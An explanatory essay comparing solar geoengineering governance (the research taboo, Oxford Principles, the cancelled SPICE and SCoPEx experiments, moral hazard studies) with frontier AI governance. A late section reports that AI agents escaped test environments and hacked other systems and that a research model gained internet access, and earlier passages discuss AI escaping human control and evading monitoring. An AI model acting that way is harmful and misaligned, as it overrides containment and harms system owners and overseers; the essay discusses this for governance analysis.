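# Solar Geoengineering Governance and Research Taboos as Analogies for Frontier AI

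## What is solar geoengineering, and why is it compared with frontier AI?

Solar geoengineering is the deliberate, large-scale reflection of sunlight to cool the Earth. Scientists also call it solar radiation modification or solar radiation management, both shortened to SRM. It would lower temperatures without removing the greenhouse gases that raise them, and nobody has used it at a scale large enough to affect the climate. For two decades, researchers, campaigners and governments have argued over who may study, test or deploy it.

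Some writers on artificial intelligence treat that argument as a precedent. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. People who fear it want developers to hold back, as scientists did for decades with solar geoengineering, despite its large promised benefits. The two are also compared because in both fields a single actor might do something that affects everybody.

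### How stratospheric aerosol injection works

The most studied form of solar geoengineering is stratospheric aerosol injection, which means spreading fine reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. Aircraft would carry sulfur, probably as sulfur dioxide, into the lower stratosphere, where it would form droplets of sulfuric acid that reflect a small part of sunlight. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. Mount Pinatubo put about 20 million tons of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere in 1991, and the planet cooled by about 0.5°C over the next two years, according to *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), a paper on the economics of deployment.

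Planetary-scale injection is attractive because it could work quickly. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) reports that it could begin to lower the global average temperature within months. However, the cooling would be uneven and would also change the water cycle. Climate models give conflicting results on whether rainfall would rise or fall in some regions. *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (Tang and Kemp, 2024) adds that monsoon areas would probably lose rain under a large programme and that a poor choice of particle could deplete the ozone layer. Injection would not remove carbon dioxide from the air, so the oceans would continue to acidify.

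Tang and Kemp judge that, on present evidence, none of this direct damage looks like a global catastrophe. A leading scientist went further at a New York panel in September 2026, arguing that the technology has no "showstopper" risks (*Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel*, 2026). Such reassurance relies on models of a well-run programme. Hack, McNeill and colleagues point out in *Engineering and logistical concerns add practical limitations to stratospheric aerosol injection strategies* that most modelling studies assume optimal deployment. Tang and Kemp similarly complain that the studies assume decades of smooth international cooperation and that few researchers have modelled the bad cases.

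The worst of those cases is termination shock. Sulfur particles fall out of the stratosphere within about two years, according to *Reflecting Sunlight May Be More Cost-Effective Than Cutting Methane* (2026), from CSEi, a University of Chicago research initiative. Aircraft would therefore have to keep spraying for as long as there was warming to cancel. If they stopped suddenly while greenhouse gases remained high, temperatures would jump, and the more warming the particles had masked, the larger the jump would be. Tang and Kemp describe a buffer of several months in which somebody could resume spraying and avoid the shock. A short interruption would therefore do little harm, but one long and severe enough to keep anyone from restarting could cause the shock.

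### What it would cost, and who could do it alone

Cost estimates differ largely because they assume different programmes. In 2018, researchers at Harvard and Yale estimated that a fleet of high-altitude planes would cost $2 billion to $3 billion a year, as reported in Futurism's *Earth Angel*. Their programme would start 15 years later and only halve the growth in the warming influence of human activity, according to Physics World's *Could an anti-global warming atmospheric spraying program really work?* AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, gave a range of $1 billion to $10 billion a year in *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), compared with global benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) gave a figure of tens of billions of dollars a year for a larger programme.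 All these estimates cover only direct costs, and exclude any harm the cooling does to some countries and the effects of how those countries respond.

Many writers conclude from such figures that one country could act alone. ECGI's *Cooling the planet on credit* states that many countries have the technical ability and money to use the technology, and that any of them could go ahead by itself. But in November 2026, Harvard's Salata Institute reported in *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the Earth's temperature.

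Horton and colleagues had already given detailed reasons to doubt that a lone actor could deploy solar geoengineering. They consider a rapid deployment that would leave the planet 1°C cooler by 2050 than it would otherwise be. This would require up to several hundred aircraft that can carry heavy loads to high altitude, and no such aircraft exists. Only a small group of aerospace firms could design one, and they rely so heavily on their governments as customers that they would not build it against those governments' wishes. That rules out a lone billionaire and leaves about ten states: the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan, Brazil, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The planes would also need bases in the tropics or subtropics of both hemispheres, which six of the ten states can access today.

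The last obstacle is political, because other states could resist. Horton and colleagues judge that only the United States and China have enough power to continue against strong opposition. They call this conclusion provisional, and it applies to one extreme scenario that they do not consider sensible. A slower or smaller programme would be less demanding to run, though perhaps not by much. Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024) reports that Wake Smith, one of Horton's co-authors, said only the largest economies could fund the upfront costs of a scheme to cool just the poles.

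Technology could loosen these limits. SRM360's *Planes for SAI May Be Closer and Cheaper Than Previously Thought* reports that a small aerospace company has presented a plan for a suitable plane that would take less time and money than earlier research suggested. Reynolds and Wagner's *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering* explores how environmental groups or other private actors could do without an air force by releasing large numbers of small balloons. For now, however, a state that can pay for solar geoengineering may still be unable to carry it out. Deployment by a small rogue state therefore looks unlikely, but nobody else could stop the two states that remain.

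### The research taboo and Crutzen's article

Smith reported in 2024 that there had been no field experiments on injecting aerosols into the stratosphere. This is partly because researchers did little work on geoengineering for decades. *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* (Lehmann, 2023) traces solar geoengineering to a 1965 report to the American president, which raised the possibility of brightening the surface of the ocean. Yet researchers published only one or two papers a year on geoengineering before 2006, by AI Impacts' count.

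No law stopped scientists from studying solar geoengineering, but a research taboo discouraged it. A research taboo is an informal norm within a scientific community against studying or publishing on a subject, enforced only by concern about what colleagues will think. Jessica Wan, a climate scientist at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, said in *'It's extremely controversial'* (O'Callaghan, 2026) that people had typically seen solar geoengineering as a way to deter efforts to cut emissions. *Solar radiation management* (Jinnah and Dove, 2025), a history of the field's governance, gives this worry, known as moral hazard, as a primary reason for the taboo.

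Paul Crutzen, a Nobel Prize-winning atmospheric chemist, broke with the norm in 2006 in the journal *Climatic Change*. He wrote that cutting emissions remained the better course, but that attempts to do so had been "grossly unsuccessful", so scientists should study the benefits and risks of reflecting sunlight. He did not recommend deployment. By 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 papers a year, and that year Britain's Royal Society issued the first major expert assessment.

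AI Impacts calls Crutzen an editor of the journal, whose name it gives as "Climate Change". This looks like a slip, since Jinnah and Dove describe his piece as an editorial, and writing an editorial does not make someone the journal's editor.

The jump in publications is consistent with the usual account that one article ended the taboo, but it doesn't prove it. Emissions were still rising, and someone else might have written a similar article a year or two later. The episode does show that the taboo was fragile. It limited the volume of research for decades, even though the idea was publicly known, but it lasted only as long as every scientist with enough standing to challenge it chose not to. A taboo on frontier AI research would have the same weakness, and the financial incentive to break it would be far larger.

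### Differing preferences and differing beliefs

As Crutzen's article illustrates, restraint can fail when a single actor abandons it. Two easily confused models explain why this might be bad for everyone else.

A free driver is an actor able to impose a cheap, global intervention on everyone at the level it prefers. Suppose three countries would like 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0°C of cooling. Cooling costs next to nothing, and no country can undo what another has done. The country that wants 1.0°C will keep adding particles until it gets 1.0°C, whatever the others do. If each country's loss is the square of the gap between what it wanted and what it got, the losses add up to:

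0.8² + 0.5² + 0² = 0.89

At the average preference, about 0.57°C, they come to:

0.37² + 0.07² + 0.43² ≈ 0.33

The free driver's choice thus scores nearly three times as high as the compromise, and higher scores are worse. A complete ban, which leaves cooling at zero, scores 0.2² + 0.5² + 1.0² = 1.29, worse than either. The sum leaves out side effects and termination shock, which a ban would avoid, so it does not prove that a ban is worse overall. It does show that stopping the free driver and stopping the technology are separate aims.

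In Lehmann's model, countries can cool or warm the planet, or use sanctions to counter one another, and every country also suffers from the risk that the activity itself creates. He takes one bloc that wants 2°C of cooling and another that wants 1°C of warming. Without an agreement, the first deploys 5/3 units of cooling, the second responds with 4/3 units of warming, and the temperature falls by a third of a degree. If the blocs agreed on that temperature in advance, they could reach it with a third of a unit of cooling instead of three units of combined effort. Lehmann contrasts this result with early work on free driving, such as a 2015 model by the economist Martin Weitzman that left out sanctions and countermeasures. Lehmann's model is simple and has only two players, but its result is consistent with the argument of Horton and colleagues that the most eager country no longer sets the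 global temperature alone once others can resist.

The unilateralist's curse can arise even when actors share the same goal. If any one of them can take a step alone, the most optimistic actor determines whether it happens, even if that actor is mistaken. Suppose five actors all want to avoid harm, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmful step to be safe. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead. If the step required approval from three of the five, the chance of a mistake would fall below 1%.

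The result depends heavily on the number of actors. With the ten states that Horton and colleagues consider technically capable, the same arithmetic gives 65%; with the two that could defy strong opposition, it gives 19%. The result also depends on how independent the actors' judgments are. Actors who read the same evidence and share the same blind spots tend to err together, which lowers the 41% towards 10% but also makes a majority vote a much weaker safeguard.

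The free-driver problem comes from differing preferences. The three countries could agree on all the facts about the climate and still want different temperatures, so they need a bargain, compensation or a credible threat. The unilateralist's curse comes from differing beliefs and can arise even among actors with the same goals. The remedy is to pool evidence and give weight to the judgement of those who decline to act.

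The unilateralist's curse fits AI developers better than the free-driver model does. No developer wants a catastrophe in the way that a hot country wants more cooling, and an AI system that escaped human control would endanger its makers along with everyone else. Developers disagree about how likely that is, and the one with the lowest estimate has the least reason to wait. The fit is still only partial. Profit and prestige go to whoever builds the most capable system, which gives each developer a motive to believe a low estimate. Neither model includes a race, in which actors gain by moving before the others. Solar geoengineering may involve this kind of rivalry too. Horton (2026), in *Solar Geoengineering as a Status Symbol in International Politics*, suggests that a state might deploy it conspicuously to signal its power, whatever it thinks about the climate.

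### Baum's dilemma, and lessons in the other direction

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute discussed solar geoengineering and advanced AI together well before the current generation of AI models. *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) defines a "great downside dilemma" as a decision civilisation must make about whether to take a risk that would greatly improve the human condition if it worked out but could end civilisation if it did not. One of his precedents is the first nuclear test, which some physicists had worried might ignite the atmosphere. His two future cases are stratospheric geoengineering and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is intelligent across a wide range of domains.

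The downside of geoengineering is that it could stop at the worst moment. Baum thinks that in normal times only incompetent or malicious people would stop the spraying. But a war or pandemic could also stop it, and rapid warming would then hit a population already in trouble. He thinks this "double catastrophe" could conceivably end in extinction. He cites a 0.1% to 1% annual chance of nuclear war and infers that one is virtually certain over hundreds or thousands of years. That inference depends heavily on which figure is right. Over 200 years, a constant 1% annual chance gives an 87% chance of war, while 0.1% gives 18%.

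With AGI, the danger is the technology itself, which might kill everyone while pursuing a badly chosen goal. Baum weighs this against the possible benefits and the chance that AGI would remove other threats. He asks whether it would be right to launch AGI if it had a 50% chance of killing everyone but humanity had a 60% chance of dying out without it, and he leaves the question open. He links AGI to geoengineering through desperation, arguing that a world suffering badly from heat, poverty or the threat of war has less to lose and will find either gamble more attractive. Improving conditions by other means, including ordinary emission cuts, therefore makes both less attractive.

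Baum does not conclude that society should use either technology. He says civilisation might survive the worst of ordinary warming but collapse if geoengineering stopped abruptly, and in that case it should abstain from geoengineering however painful the warming became. He also wants research on geoengineering to proceed now, so that society eventually decides wisely. Study without commitment is harder to picture for AI, because researchers learn about the most capable systems largely by building them.

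Geoengineering specialists have since begun to look to AI for lessons. In March 2026, the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering, a group founded in 2023, opened a series on what their field might learn from gene editing, carbon removal and AI. In *When Governance Lags*, Peterson and Nicholson (2026) chose AI for what it shows about pursuing security and exercising restraint. They offer the comparisons as orientation rather than prediction.

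*Readiness Is Not a Destination* (Peterson 2026) describes a two-day meeting in Washington in June, where the Alliance brought together nearly twenty researchers and practitioners from AI, public health, energy and climate intervention. They favoured building oversight alongside research, before controversy narrows the options. One participant asked who benefits if governance stays weak, implying that powerful actors may want to keep rules from being made. Another observed that the field had not settled whether solar geoengineering is the pandemic or the vaccine. The Alliance's series uses AI as an example of governance under strain, so anyone who takes solar geoengineering as a model for AI is drawing on a field whose own members are still looking for models.

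## Can research rules make a feared experiment acceptable?

Once Crutzen's article had weakened the taboo, scientists who wanted to study solar geoengineering needed another way to reassure people who feared it. One approach was to write rules requiring researchers to publish their plans, consult the people affected and accept outside review, so that the public might tolerate experiments it would otherwise reject. Teams in Britain and the United States planned two small balloon flights under such rules, but neither took place.

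### The Oxford Principles

In 2009 a committee of the British House of Commons opened an inquiry into how to govern geoengineering. Five academics, Steve Rayner, Catherine Redgwell, Julian Savulescu, Nick Pidgeon and Tim Kruger, sent it a list that soon acquired the name Oxford Principles. Rayner, Heyward and colleagues (2013), in *The Oxford Principles*, give the original text, which comes to this:

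1. Geoengineering to be regulated as a public good. Companies may take part, but public bodies should regulate it in the public interest.
2. Public participation in decisions. Researchers should notify, consult and ideally obtain the prior informed consent of the people their work affects.
3. Disclosure of research plans and open publication of results, including negative results.
4. Independent assessment of impacts, both environmental and socio-economic, by a body separate from the researchers.
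5. Governance before deployment. Nobody should decide whether to deploy until robust governance structures are in place.

The Commons committee endorsed the principles in 2010 as a guide to research but thought some aspects needed further development. The British government then endorsed the committee's report.

A 2012 editorial in *Nature* criticized the principles for lacking specific instructions. Rayner and colleagues replied that the principles work like legal ones, such as due process, which does not decide any particular case. Similarly, nobody can list in advance every way a doctor might be negligent, but patients would worry if there were no rule against negligence. Rayner and colleagues also cite the Belmont Principles for medical research on people. The US government never formally adopted these, but the boards that approve American studies refer to them.

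Rayner and colleagues proposed making the principles specific through a written protocol for each technology at each stage, from computer simulation to field trial. Researchers would explain how they meet all five principles, and an outside reviewer could stop them from moving to the next stage. A university ethics committee might be enough for computer modelling, but an experiment whose effects could cross borders would need reviewers from every country it might affect.

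This is a good answer to *Nature*, but it depends on somebody setting up review boards. The Belmont Principles have influence because such boards already exist to apply them, and geoengineering had none. Rayner and colleagues also left open whether an affected community could veto an experiment. They assumed that some research should go ahead, so the principles offer little to a person who thinks none should.

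### SPICE, the first trial of the stage gates

SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) was a British project that planned to spray a little water from a one-kilometre hose held up by a tethered balloon. In September 2011 its public funder postponed the test at one of these review points, known as stage gates, because the team had not communicated enough with the public. Meanwhile, more than 50 campaign groups signed a letter against the test. Currie's *Geoengineering Tensions* recounts that the researchers themselves cancelled the flight in May 2012, citing the lack of rules for such research and a possible conflict of interest, since one investigator had a patent application for the technology.

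Rayner and colleagues thought the stage gate had served its purpose well. Currie worries more about what followed, because scientists and funders have to choose among many possible projects and take the failure of a prominent, low-risk test as a sign that the whole subject is a bad bet. Both can be right, since a review that catches a real fault in one project may also drive careful people out of the field.

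### SCoPEx from proposal to cancellation

Harvard researchers led by David Keith and Frank Keutsch proposed the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, in 2014. It was meant to improve the computer models that scientists use to estimate the risks and benefits of solar geoengineering. The Keutsch Group warned that the models' limitations might be making the results look too good.

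A balloon with propellers would climb to about 20 km and release between 100 g and 2 kg of material, probably calcium carbonate, the mineral in limestone. The release would form a plume about 1 km long and 100 m across. The balloon would then fly back through the plume to measure how the particles behaved and changed the chemistry of the air. One of the team's aims was to find out whether any particle could reflect sunlight while damaging ozone less than sulfur does.

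The 2014 SCoPEx design paper, *Stratospheric controlled perturbation experiment*, considered a version that would release under 1 kg of sulfuric acid per flight. By its figures, a passenger jet crossing the Atlantic releases 180 kg in six hours, or half a kilogram a minute. A SCoPEx flight would have released no more than a jet does in about two minutes.

In 2018, *Towards legitimacy of the solar geoengineering research enterprise* recommended setting up an independent advisory committee for such research, and Harvard did so in 2019. The committee reviewed safety, finances, legal questions, scientific merit and public engagement, but it could only advise the university.

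The team's first planned flight, in June 2021, would have tested the balloon's steering, power and communications without releasing any particles. The team picked Kiruna in northern Sweden, where the Swedish Space Corporation launches balloons. According to the Keutsch Group, an American operator had dropped out because it could no longer obtain launch services, and the pandemic had made other American sites impractical. But the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous people of the region, says in *Support the Indigenous peoples voices call on Harvard to shut down* that it was told Indigenous peoples in the United States had stopped the project there.

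The Harvard team had not consulted the Saami. *Dimming the midnight sun?* (Oksanen, 2023) reports that they learned of the flight from the Indigenous Environmental Network, which belongs to a campaign against geoengineering. In late February 2021 the Saami Council and Swedish environmental groups wrote to the advisory committee that there were no acceptable reasons for conducting SCoPEx in Sweden or anywhere else. The Council accepted that the experiment might have little or no effect on its surroundings, but objected because it saw the tests as a first step towards legitimising a technology that would make humans the masters of nature.

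In March the advisory committee recommended suspending the flight until there had been fuller public engagement in Sweden. At the end of the month the Swedish Space Corporation announced that it and Harvard had jointly decided not to fly in 2021. SRM360's *Outdoor SRM Experiments* attributes the cancellation to the Swedish government, but neither the Council nor the research team mentions a government decision.

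The engagement in Sweden never happened. More than 30 Indigenous organisations later signed a letter asking Harvard to cancel the whole project, and in 2023 Keith left for the University of Chicago. Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx*, Harvard's official announcement, states that the team told the committee in August 2023 that it had suspended work. The SCoPEx Advisory Committee (2024) puts this in "late 2023". On 18 March 2024 the committee published its final report, and Harvard announced that Keutsch was no longer pursuing the experiment, which had not released any particles.

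### Why SCoPEx ended

The 2021 suspension has well-documented causes. The Saami Council objected, the committee advised waiting, and Harvard and the launch company agreed. It is less clear why the project was finally cancelled. Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* reports that Keutsch said he felt it was time to turn to other research on solar geoengineering. *Controversial Harvard Geoengineering Project Abandoned After Advisory Committee Report*, by Frumkin and Peng, reports that Keith blamed critical news coverage and pressure from activists. No regulator had banned the experiment, and the committee's closing statement set out conditions for any future flight. Opposition clearly stopped the Swedish launch and set the project back by years, but what Keutsch and Keith have told reporters doesn't show how much it contributed to Keutsch's decision three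 years later.

Each side then used the outcome to support its own argument. Geoengineering Monitor's *The HOME! Alliance celebrates the defeat of a high-profile solar geoengineering experiment* presents it as a victory over an attempt to make the technology respectable. The Saami Council welcomed the decision and hoped it would set a precedent. The Council attributed the decision to Harvard, but Harvard's announcement attributes it to Keutsch.

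Gernot Wagner, who once ran Harvard's geoengineering programme, says in *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment* (Temple, 2024) that when responsible researchers withdraw, they leave room for irresponsible ones. His best example would be Make Sunsets, a start-up that releases balloons of sulfur dioxide and sells "cooling credits". It began in 2022, before Harvard cancelled the experiment, so only the earlier delays could have made room for it.

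Shuchi Talati, who co-chaired the SCoPEx advisory committee, has heard people cite the project as proof that governance cannot work for small experiments. Some conclude that researchers should be left alone, others that research should stop. Talati disagrees with both and argues that the committee was created too late but left a model that others can improve. She has a stake in that judgement, but Harvard appointed the committee five years after the researchers first proposed the experiment, which supports her point about the delay.

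### The first such experiment, or the sixth?

*Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024) states that SCoPEx would have been the world's first outdoor stratospheric aerosol injection experiment. It has also been described as the sixth outdoor experiment in solar climate intervention. Both descriptions can be true because solar climate intervention is a much wider category, which also includes work on brightening or thinning clouds and releases of particles in the lower atmosphere.

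SRM360's timeline lists six projects before SCoPEx, including a Russian release of particles between 2008 and 2010, a 2011 study of clouds over the eastern Pacific, and trials of sea-salt sprayers on the Great Barrier Reef. SCoPEx would be sixth without SPICE, which never flew.

The claim that SCoPEx would have been the first experiment holds only if "experiment" is defined to exclude a project called SATAN. SATAN sent up balloons in 2021 and 2022, one of which released about 400 g of sulfur dioxide in the stratosphere. Other researchers have questioned whether this had any scientific merit. IPSL's *Gaining a better understanding of solar geoengineering experiments* describes a 2026 classification that excludes private operations without peer-reviewed protocols, suitable instruments or transparent monitoring.

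Definitions determine who has to follow the rules. The teams behind the Pacific study and a similar one in the Alps never called their work solar geoengineering. Harvard's team did, and Talati (2025), in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, explains that Harvard created a committee because of this unprecedented label. Researchers who want to avoid such oversight might conclude that they should call their work something else.

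### What the advisory committee learned

The committee advises researchers to start public engagement as early as possible, include social scientists in the team while still designing the experiment, avoid assuming what a community will worry about, and have a plan for responding to what they hear. Sikina Jinnah, another co-chair, told UC Santa Cruz that she and some colleagues would have needed to see more work on engagement before they could recommend going ahead.

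Louise Bedsworth, who chaired the committee for a time, describes its difficulties in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*. The committee joined the project several years in, too late to influence the early choices, and critics accused Harvard of creating it to justify the experiment. The committee and the scientists also struggled over which of them should lead the engagement. She quotes one of the lead investigators as saying that if they did this again, "we won't be open in the same way".

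That remark raises a serious problem for anyone who hopes to build trust through openness. SCoPEx published its plans and attracted years of protest. If other scientists decide that secrecy is safer, rules meant to increase scrutiny of research will reduce it. Writing in *Science* in August 2024, Jinnah and colleagues argued that standardised or centralised governance, set up in advance, could lessen such tensions. With standing rules, each team would at least not have to devise its own while already facing opposition.

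Two other experiments help show what engaging local people can achieve. In Alameda, California, a University of Washington team began spraying sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier in 2024. The team had checked that the work was legal but had not consulted residents first, and the city council stopped the experiment even though independent studies found no harm to health or the environment. Researchers on the Great Barrier Reef got the consent of the local Indigenous organisation, which sent an observer, and their cloud-brightening trial went ahead. Oksanen contrasts the Reef trial with Kiruna and blames SCoPEx's failure to consult for hardening Indigenous opposition.

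The comparison is suggestive, but consultation was not the only difference between the two cases. The Australian team presented its work as a way to protect the reef that the community lives beside. SCoPEx offered Kiruna no comparable benefit, and the Saami Council rejected the aim of the research as well as Harvard's handling of it. Earlier consultation might only have produced an earlier refusal. In that case the rules would have worked without making the experiment acceptable, since Principle 2 calls for seeking consent where possible and people can withhold it.

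Voluntary rules also don't bind researchers who decline to adopt them. In 2025, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) announced funding for five outdoor experiments. It requires public environmental assessments and local engagement, and any effects must fade within 24 hours or be fully reversible, but it can impose these conditions only on projects it funds. Stardust Solutions, a company that has raised $60 million to develop and patent its own particle, was operating without outside oversight when Talati wrote in December 2025.

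### Applying the principles to frontier AI

Talati uses AI as her example of a technology that has developed faster than its rules. Since she wrote, governments and companies have set up or proposed several arrangements that resemble parts of the Oxford Principles.

Disclosure is the hardest principle to transfer to frontier AI. Rayner and colleagues wanted complete openness, with no exception for national security, and put the burden of proof on anyone who wished to restrict it. They knew that malicious people could misuse published research but thought openness should normally take priority. Plans for a balloon carrying chalk would be of little use to such people. A full description of how to evade an AI company's monitoring, or the files needed to run a dangerous model, could be used for harm straight away, so publishing everything would be reckless in frontier AI. A narrower rule would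 give outside evaluators access to material withheld from the public.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how fragile that compromise can be. In October 2026 the company announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. The Associated Press reported these accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

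The public evidence does not show whether OpenAI or the researchers are right. Even if OpenAI is right, its staff needed a clear rule about what they could tell an evaluator and how. If the researchers are right, the company punished the kind of disclosure that independent review depends on. In either case, OpenAI decided what counted as a breach while its own work was under review, which is a weak basis for outside scrutiny.

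Independent assessment is further along in AI than it ever was for SCoPEx. Harvard's committee could only advise, and only at Harvard's request. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, The Next Web, August 2026).

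The closest match to governance before deployment is a set of internal checks at OpenAI. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026), the company now uses safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough, and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to public release. These steps closely resemble stage gates, but OpenAI sets its own requirements, whereas Rayner and colleagues wanted a third party with the authority to say no.

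The MONITOR Act, proposed by US senator Adam Schiff, would supply that authority by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and would create a regulator within the Commerce Department. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that the act was not law as of 4 December 2026. Both arrangements also come late by the standard of Principle 5, since companies have already released many generations of frontier models.

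### When the research itself can do harm

People on both sides of the SCoPEx dispute largely agreed that the experiment was physically harmless, but they argued about where it would lead. AI research raises that worry too, but it can also hurt people directly. The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got out of test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters (December 2026) noted in its account of a Bloomberg report. OpenAI also paused some of its work in September 2026 after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

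Under the Oxford stage gates, scrutiny would increase as research moved outdoors. Rayner and colleagues thought that legal regulation of computer simulations would be overkill. That makes sense for sulfur, because a simulated particle can't damage the ozone layer. But almost all AI research takes place on computers, so the same scale would put the most dangerous work in the least supervised category. A better measure for AI would be what a system could reach and do if its containment failed.

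Consultation is also less useful here. Harvard could have found out who lived near Kiruna, but a company testing an agent cannot know in advance whose computers the agent might attack, so it has nobody in particular to ask for consent. It also could not promise that any effects will disappear within a day, as ARIA's researchers must. Secure containment therefore has to make the test acceptable, as public engagement might have done in Sweden.

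It is also unclear whether existing law covers such tests. The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to the Reuters account. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. But some lawyers argue that a research exemption in the EU's AI Act covers this testing, as The Next Web (October 2026) reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. As adopted in 2024, the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The companies can therefore argue that they were running laboratory tests, while the Commission can respond that a test is no longer confined to the laboratory once the agent enters someone else's system.

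Geoengineering also has a research exemption, with stricter terms. In a Convention on Biological Diversity decision quoted by the Keutsch Group, countries agreed to hold off on geoengineering that may affect biodiversity, except for small-scale scientific studies. Those studies must take place in a controlled setting, be needed to gather specific data, and undergo a thorough assessment of their possible effects beforehand. An AI exemption on the same terms would still cover ordinary laboratory work, but not a test that a company had failed to contain.

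## Does work on a technical remedy weaken efforts to remove the danger?

Research rules can make an experiment safer and more open, but they do not address the worry behind the old research taboo, that the prospect of geoengineering weakens efforts to cut emissions. Some critics of AI companies now raise a similar worry about AI safety research.

### A term from insurance

In insurance, moral hazard is the tendency of insured people to take less care because the insurer will pay for most of the loss. A homeowner with fire insurance has less reason to replace old wiring. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) describes how Albert Lin applied the idea to geoengineering in 2013. In this analogy, research is the insurance policy, the government that pays for it is the insurer, and the public is the homeowner.

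The insurance term "moral hazard" fits solar geoengineering only loosely. An insurer has signed a contract to pay, whereas nobody has promised to cool the planet, and a public that relaxed would itself suffer from the warming. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, a brief on Gernot Wagner's website, calls the term a misnomer for crowding out, in which one measure displaces another. The insurance comparison works better across generations. People alive today could emit more and leave the results to their descendants, who would be in the position of an insurer that never agreed to the policy.

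### How a remedy could displace emission cuts

Individuals might worry less about climate change, and perhaps fly more or stop supporting a carbon tax. Governments might deliberately replace some emission cuts with geoengineering because the combination costs less. Companies that profit from fossil fuels might use geoengineering as an excuse to delay emission cuts, whether or not they believe in it.

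A small model with invented numbers illustrates what a government might do. Suppose it faces 3 units of climate danger. It chooses emission cuts *a* and expects geoengineering to remove a further *g*. It wants the lowest total of two costs, the cost of the cuts and the damage from whatever danger remains:

½a² + ½(3 − a − g)²

The total is lowest when a little more cutting would cost as much as the damage it prevented. That happens when a = 3 − a − g, so:

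a = (3 − g)/2

Without geoengineering, the government cuts 1.5 units and 1.5 units of danger remain. If it expects geoengineering to remove 1 unit, it cuts only 1.0, which should leave 1.0. But if geoengineering then fails, the remaining danger is 2.0 instead of 1.5. The total costs are:

| Emission cuts | If geoengineering works | If geoengineering fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 2.25 |

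Cutting less is therefore rational if the remedy works and harmful if it fails. With these numbers, the lower level of cuts is better only if the remedy has more than a 50% chance of working. A government that thought the chance was exactly 50% would do best to choose 1.25. The danger is that a government will cut too little because it overestimates the remedy's chance of working or because others would bear the harm if it failed.

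In *Solar Climate Intervention*, a pair of replies by Joseph Aldy and McLaren, Aldy points out that real governments don't start from the best possible level of emissions cuts. He doubts that governments that have cut too little for decades would adjust so neatly. He also notes that substitution is ordinary in climate policy. Installing solar panels reduces the emissions that a more efficient appliance can save, yet few people call that a moral hazard.

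### Experiments on the public

Most experiments have tested whether individuals reduce their own mitigation efforts when they learn about a technical remedy. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2015), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, gave €10 each to 658 people in Germany, who could keep the money or buy carbon offsets at €1 apiece. People who had read only about climate change bought 4.0 offsets on average, while those who had also read about stratospheric aerosol injection bought 4.6. The difference was not statistically significant, but after adjusting for factors such as education and belief in offsets, the researchers estimated a significant increase of about 0.8 offsets.

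Even people who thought injection would work did not buy fewer offsets, which counts against the simplest version of the moral hazard argument. The evidence for an increase in purchases is weaker because it depends on the adjustment. The researchers also excluded nearly half of the 1,262 people who finished the study, mainly for going too fast to have read the text or for answering "don't know" to an important question.

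Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) found in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?* that information about geoengineering increased Americans' support for a national carbon tax. But Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo cite an American study by Raimi and colleagues in which reading about geoengineering reduced support for emission cuts.

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo suspected that differences in method might explain some of these conflicts. Participants may also change their behaviour if they guess what a study is about, so the researchers disguised the purpose of their own experiment by including texts on abortion and gene editing. They then let 2,284 Americans donate up to 30 pence of their earnings. Among participants who had read about geoengineering, 15.4% gave to a climate charity, compared with 14.3% of those who had read about ordinary emission cuts and 14.8%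 of those who had read nothing about the climate. Reading about geoengineering also had no significant effect on clicks on a climate petition or support for a carbon tax.

The researchers could rule out a change of five percentage points or more in the share of people donating, but not a fall of four points, which would mean losing more than a quarter of the donors. Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, also found no average effect on support for cutting emissions among 2,509 US residents.

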